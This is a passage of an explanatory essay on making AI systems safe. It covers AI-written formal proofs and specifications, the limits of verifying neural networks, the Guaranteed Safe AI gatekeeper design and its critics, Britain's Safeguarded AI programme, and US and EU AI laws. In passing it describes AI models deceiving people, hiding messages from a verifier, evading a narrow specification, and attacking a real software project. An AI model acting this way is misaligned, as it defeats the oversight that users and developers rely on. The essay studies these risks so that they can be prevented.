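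For the last five days or so, Hickey kept a careful record of his time. He worked for about 37 hours while the agents added 57,000 lines of Lean, or roughly 1,500 lines an hour. The seL4 team averaged under six lines an hour, assuming each person worked 1,800 hours a year. By this crude measure, Hickey was about 270 times as fast. The comparison overstates the gain, since much of the Lean was mathematics already proved on paper, and AI-written proofs may be longer than necessary. But it still makes a hundredfold reduction in the human time needed for proofs look possible.

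Hickey is more cautious than his headline numbers might suggest. He gives no dollar cost per theorem, because a subscription doesn't price each request. The project calculated how much verification added to its costs, but withdrew the figure the same day when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. He is also a specialist, and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

The hardware is only partly verified. In the design submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs checked in Lean, and agents wrote the rest in the usual way. Tools other than proof assistants checked some of the steps between the Lean designs and the final circuit. The chip isn't due until May 2027.

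The project's error log helps show where work remains. Over two weeks, the checks caught about 255 design errors, including theorems that didn't state quite what they were supposed to, and no incorrect proof got through.

### When the specification costs more than the proof

If proof became 100 times cheaper, the break-even point for seL4 would fall from $46,000 per error to $460. On that figure alone, almost any serious program would be worth proving.

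But somebody also has to write the specification. By Jackson and Wing's rule of thumb, that would cost about a tenth as much as the original $4 million proof, or another $400,000:

| Case | Proof | Specification | Total | Break-even cost per error, with 87 errors | Break-even cost per error, with 8.7 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cost of proof | $4,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,400,000 | $51,000 | $506,000 |
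| Proof 100 times cheaper | $40,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 | $5,100 | $51,000 |
| Proof free | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $4,600 | $46,000 |
| Proof 100 times cheaper, specification 10 times cheaper | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $920 | $9,200 |

The total cost falls by a factor of ten instead of 100, and the specification's share of it rises from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. Making the proofs free would then save only another $40,000, so further savings have to come mainly from the specification.

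A tenfold fall in the cost of proof could still change who is willing to pay for it. In the earlier example, the errors would have cost the supplier $870,000, far too little to justify a proof at the original cost. At the new cost of $440,000, the proof saves the supplier money even before counting its users' losses. Cheaper proof can therefore partly solve the problem that suppliers pay for rigour while others benefit, at least where errors cost the supplier something.

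The calculation also leaves out a benefit for programs that need to run fast. Bernardi and colleagues quote a report that formal checking lets cautious engineers try bolder optimisations, because they can find out whether a change is safe before making it.

Large systems will remain difficult to verify. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other big verification projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, cutting the cost of each line of proof by a factor of 100 would let the same budget cover a statement only ten times as long.

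### Can AI write the specification too?

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model solved 85 per cent of them when it worked in the ordinary way and 95 per cent when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than in the ordinary way. AI auditors looking for holes passed only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote.

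About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some input. So formal specifications could improve on testing, but the model couldn't achieve that improvement without help.

The usual fault was a specification that covered part of what the program should do and left the rest open. One of the 500 problems was a chart-drawing program that cut off part of a histogram, because it calculated the edges of the chart from a simplified set of points. The correct specification has two parts:

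- Every point lies inside the box.
- Each side of the box touches at least one point.

If a model leaves out the second part, a program could draw a box a million times too large and still pass the proof, while the user sees a histogram shrunk to a dot.

Hickey's partial remedy is to prove that a simpler statement, such as an ordinary test, follows from the full specification. In the earlier example of a program that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification should imply that the program returns 5 when given 3 and 5. This follows only if the specification includes the line requiring the result to be one of the two inputs. Without that line, the program could return 6, so the attempt to prove the test would fail and reveal the gap. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right test.

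Careful human reviewers also missed several errors in the specifications in *Vero*. AI agents exposed these errors by proving that some requirements were impossible to meet or that the reference code violated them. AI can probably do most to reduce the work of specification by looking for contradictions and strange consequences, while a person decides what the software is for. Kleppmann expected specification to become the main challenge, but counted this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

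### Are companies using it?

Most of the evidence still comes from research projects, so Kleppmann's prediction hasn't come true yet. Amazon is the clearest exception, but it was already proving some of its code correct before AI could help much. Eight of the 12 people who wrote *SWE-Proof* work for Amazon's cloud division, which suggests that the company expects the cost of verification to keep falling.

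Donaldson reports that Amazon's engineers have also been frustrated to see verified code stop passing the checker after small edits that seemed unrelated to the proof. In Amazon's access-control system, this became bad enough to delay releases. The programs were still correct, but the automatic solver could no longer find the proof. Donaldson thinks AI agents could take over the tedious job of adjusting proofs until they pass again.

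The software that runs AI models is a good candidate for formal verification. A chatbot's server handles questions from many customers at once, often on the same chip. A bug could let one customer see another's data or bring down a service that hospitals and banks rely on. Donaldson and colleagues have started a project called Keystone to build a verified version of this software. Unusually for such a large system, the software has a clean specification. A language model is a mathematical function that takes the text so far and calculates what comes next, and the server should give the same result as that function, whatever shortcuts it uses to run faster.

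Keystone also shows why proofs about ordinary software leave open whether the model itself is safe. If a model produces deceptive answers, a perfectly verified server will still deliver them to users unchanged.

### What can be proved about the network itself?

A neural network is built from simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces anything negative with zero. Here is a network with a single neuron and two inputs:

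$$y = \max(0,\ 2a - b)$$

Suppose a network's output is y = 2a − b, where a is always between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is always between 0 and 0.2. The output is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. It is highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.2. This proves that y stays between 0.6 and 1.2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The network is therefore safe if safety requires y to stay below 1.5, but unsafe if y must stay below 1, because a = 0.6 with b = 0 is a counterexample.

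Suppose one more step gives the network a final output of z = y − a. Since y is always positive here, z equals 2a − b − a, or a − b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But a tool that works through the network one step at a time uses only the ranges of y (0.6 to 1.2) and a (0.4 to 0.6), so it calculates that z is between 0 and 0.8. That range is correct but too wide. Its lower end combines the lowest y with the highest a, which never occur together. If safety requires z to be above 0.1, the network is safe but the tool can't prove it.

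The bounds tend to get looser with every layer. A tool can get exact answers by treating each neuron's zero and positive outputs as separate cases, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Practical tools combine the two approaches and rule out most combinations.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the largest neural networks that can be formally verified at about a million neurons, and only in special cases. It is an unsigned web page, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The properties verified are also narrow. A typical one is that slightly changing the brightness of a picture's pixels won't make the network mistake a stop sign for something else.

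A language model is much harder to verify than a network of a million neurons. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 4.7 million neurons of roughly this kind, with 49,152 in each of its 96 layers. It used all of them again for every word or piece of a word, so a proof about a 1,000-word conversation would have to deal with several billion neuron computations. It also had other components that are harder to analyse than these neurons.

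Better tools may close that gap, but there would still be no specification to verify a model against. A safe output for the single neuron is a number below 1.5, but "the model is honest" has no such definition. A person lies by saying something they believe to be false, so a specification would need to identify which numbers inside the network amount to a belief. The FIPA agent standards included such a rule, written in logic, and nobody could check it. The specification would also have to rule out misleading people with true statements, and whether a statement misleads someone depends on what they already think.

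Somebody could easily write a formal specification requiring that a model never output a particular password. This might be useful, but a model could satisfy it and still reveal the password by spelling it backwards.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to avoid looking inside the network. The 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees. They would put three components between a powerful AI and the world:

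- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks, before the AI's output takes effect, that it meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank. The specification is that the temperature never goes above 50 degrees. The world model consists of two facts: the heater can't raise the temperature by more than 3 degrees in a minute, and the tank can't warm by more than 2 degrees after a shutdown. Before each minute, the verifier adds 3 and 2 to the current temperature. If the total is 50 or less, the AI keeps control. Otherwise, a simple backup system turns off the heater.

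The AI will therefore lose control whenever the tank is above 45 degrees. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI. The guarantee would hold even if the AI were trying to blow up the tank, as long as the two facts are true and the AI can affect only the heater.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, describes a more general version of this design, in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover. She also addresses the worry that an AI might hide messages in its output. If a task has one correct answer, as sorting a list of numbers does, and the verifier can prove that the answer is correct and unique, the AI can only give that answer or refuse. Most valuable work, such as writing a report or designing a drug, has many acceptable answers, which leaves more room for hidden messages. Ammann suggests limiting that room when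 it can't be eliminated.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to 40.

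Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a new sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating how the virus it might produce would behave in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

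Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. The model of the chemical tank needed only two cautious limits. It contains no chemistry, and nobody had to measure the position of every molecule. Engineers can also monitor the real tank and switch to the backup if the temperature rises faster than the model allows.

Other defenders think Dickson attacked a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm instead of requiring zero. A reader's comment on Dickson's article adds that proponents wanted DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Software can mostly do this by comparing each order with a list of pathogens such as smallpox, but that doesn't protect people from a virus missing from the list.

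These replies largely answer Dickson's demand for a perfect simulation, but they work less well where the danger comes from influencing people. The heater has a top speed, but nobody knows of a similar limit on how far a clever argument could change someone's mind. A careful modeller could assume only that readers might do anything, but then the verifier would have to block every message. A critic commenting on Ammann's article asked for a sketch of a cautious but useful model of human psychology, which seems to be the hardest question for the approach. Another critic called the proposal "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration.

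Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to get better at proofs but to help little with models and specifications. He reasoned that an AI with human-level ability would only add more experts to problems on which experts had already spent millions of hours. His prediction has held up fairly well, since AI is better at writing proofs than specifications. His reasoning looks weaker after 2026, when AI solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, though AI has had no comparable success yet in modelling a human body or mind.

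Finally, Dickson asked how anyone could tell that a proof applies to the system they are using. A chatbot's user can't see which model is running, and checking would require continuous inspections that AI companies might refuse. Safety cases have the same problem. Proponents now also treat it as unsolved, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, lists it among the research problems of the British programme that funds this work.

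### How Britain's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, behind a mathematical "gatekeeper" of the kind he and his co-authors had proposed. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

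In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to train specialised AI for formal verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models had improved so quickly they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for the training into software tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs.

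ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had expected that the most dangerous AI might stay off the open market, but its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress proved this wrong. Existing projects could finish, including one on medicine supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

Ammann took over as director, and in the revised plan of May 2026 she wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for this work. Each team that builds a verified product can get £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and other teams will use AI to attack those products. The programme ends in late 2027.

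Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

This work is useful, but the original plan was for a gatekeeper to control a powerful AI, whereas the firewall protects other systems from people who use AI to attack them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other AI safety work. He also argues that companies that built only verified tools couldn't compete with those selling general-purpose AI.

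The firewall is much easier to adopt. A power company can install one without waiting for anyone else, and the company benefits the first time the firewall blocks an attack. Gatekeepers would have required the leading AI companies to restrict their own products at about the same time, mostly for other people's benefit.

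## Are AI laws and official standards forcing heavier methods?

AI laws are making companies more open about their safety methods, but mostly not forcing them to use heavier ones. American state laws require companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, but leave most of its content to them. The European Union planned something more demanding, but its detailed standards are well over a year late. None of these laws lets a regulator block a new general-purpose model before its release.

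A law can require a company to publish or file a document, follow a method, or prove a result. The main requirements so far fall mostly into the first two groups:

| Requirement | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Document |
| Tell the state about serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Document |
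| Follow the published framework | California, New York, Illinois | Method, which the company chooses |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Method |
| Meet detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring | EU | Mostly method |
| Keep a model's risks acceptable, and explain how | EU, through a voluntary code | Result, which the company judges first |

### Three states with one template

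California passed SB 53, the first of the state laws, in September 2025. It was milder than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous and how it protects models from theft, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It can put this summary in the system card it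 would probably have written anyway.

Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. It covers injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report a case like Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived someone outside Anthropic.

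New York and Illinois followed with laws that use the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical. The main differences are in timing and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
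| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

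California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise binding. But many of the promises are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also say it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework.

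Suppose a framework says that a company "may consider" pausing if a test shows a severe risk. If the company gets such a result, briefly considers pausing and then releases the model, it has kept its promise. If it had instead promised not to release any model that scored above 60 per cent on a particular test, anyone who saw the score could tell whether it had broken that promise.

Fines for broken promises give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise of an "affirmative case" less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But the law is unlikely to be the main reason, because Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since before California passed the law.

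### Registration without approval

New York and Illinois have added a requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule.

The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither law expressly authorizes the regulator to reject the statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes. New York's new oversight office can write further rules, including ones that require more reporting, but it would probably need another law to start approving models.

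### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume it has met the matching part of the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a finished standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's official journal.

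The standards being developed are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. They could matter a great deal to people applying for jobs or credit, but they are not aimed at the catastrophic risks that safety cases for advanced AI are meant to address.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). Slides from the Council of the EU give the second deadline as August 2026, but most of the standards weren't ready by then either. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

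By then the EU had changed the law's timetable. Companies had been due to follow the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed those rules to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than they expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only given itself more time.

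CEN and CENELEC defend their process as inclusive, saying in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that no other European work on AI standards has involved so many kinds of people, including small firms, academics and campaign groups. John Day's defence of ISO as representative democracy is similar. The standards bodies' argument has some merit because these standards will help determine who has obeyed the law.

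Smith, who blogs about AI standards, offers a more practical defence. The committee has few resources, is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and has to write standards for things that nobody has an established way of doing. Other European standards have been late too. The revision of a cement standard has dragged on for over a decade, and Smith suggests that AI is harder to standardise than cement.

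These are good reasons for the delay, but they also suggest that the process doesn't suit AI. Cement doesn't change much in ten years, but the best AI models of May 2023 were obsolete long before the first standard appeared.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation on a draft goes well, they will skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. They called these shortcuts exceptional and temporary.

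### Is this OSI again, or aircraft certification?

A large committee is writing the European standards by looking for consensus on methods that few people have tried, as happened with OSI. The law is supposed to back these standards, as it backs aircraft certification, but aircraft software came from experienced companies and changed slowly.

But OSI lost partly because users could choose TCP/IP instead. A company that sells hiring software in Europe can ignore the standards, but it will still have to obey the law once the rules apply. Without a standard, it has to show compliance another way, which Smith says is more complex and costly. For example, until harmonised standards for some cybersecurity rules became available in 2025, nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. So a finished standard can be worth using even if no other company has adopted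 it, which was not true of OSI.

The US rule requiring agencies to buy OSI products also took effect when few were available, and agencies avoided it through exceptions and waivers. The EU has instead kept its rules and postponed the date they apply. If it keeps to December 2027 and the standards are ready, companies will probably use them. If it postpones the rules again, companies will have good reason to hold off in case there is a third delay.

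### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Instead, it points companies to a Code of Practice that came out in July 2025, a year after the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signing doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", which could do harm on a large scale. Companies that sign the Code commit to a framework for keeping those risks "acceptable". Under the Code, they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

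METR has written a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code. A company using it would work roughly like this:

1. When it starts training a model, it begins to look for systemic risks. It always considers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.
2. It divides each risk into tiers, including at least one that its current models haven't reached. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches a tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours.
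3. It tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error.
4. Before release, it writes a Model Report on the risks and safeguards, for the EU's AI Office.
5. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for instance because the model hasn't changed.

This kind of Model Report is closer to a safety case than Anthropic's Risk Reports are, because the company must conclude that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

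The Code still lacks an outside standard for what "acceptable" means. METR points out that it doesn't prescribe the tiers or their safeguards, so companies can write their own. They have done this badly so far. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. METR doesn't believe even its own template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, although the template has gaps for companies to fill in.

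A Model Report also doesn't need a regulator's approval before release, whereas British oil platforms could not operate until HSE had accepted their safety cases. The Commission can step in later. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could limit the damage from a model that runs on a company's own servers, but would do little about one that people had already downloaded.

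### Does the law just copy what companies already do?

Lawmakers have mostly copied existing practice. California's wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. New York's legislature used almost the same words.

Some stricter proposals have failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed a requirement for annual independent audits from its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the requirement in the December 2025 version, but the final text does not include it.

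A law that copies current practice can still be useful. It makes the less careful companies catch up and stops the others from abandoning the practice when it becomes inconvenient.

The best counterexample is Illinois' audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says has no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. This goes beyond what most companies had promised, since seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero even on internal audits.

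The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether its models are safe. That could still be valuable, because an outsider checking whether promised safeguards were on might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's filters weren't running on some contractors' conversations. But an auditor could do much less if the company's framework commits it to very little.

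The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They may have expected the audits to be fairly cheap, or wanted their competitors to face them too. Either way, their support makes the audit requirement weaker evidence that a state can impose a method the leading companies oppose.

As written, the EU's Code also goes beyond current practice. According to METR, it defines "state of the art" as something that "goes beyond best practice". In Stelling, Murray and colleagues' study, a company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. If the Commission enforced the definition strictly, nearly every signatory would have a lot of work to do.

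Europe's standards for high-risk AI systems went furthest beyond existing practice, and the EU had to postpone the rules that depended on them. Illinois asked for less. It requires audits of whether a company follows its own policies, which auditors already know how to do, although they will need people who understand advanced AI. The state also gave everyone about 18 months to prepare.
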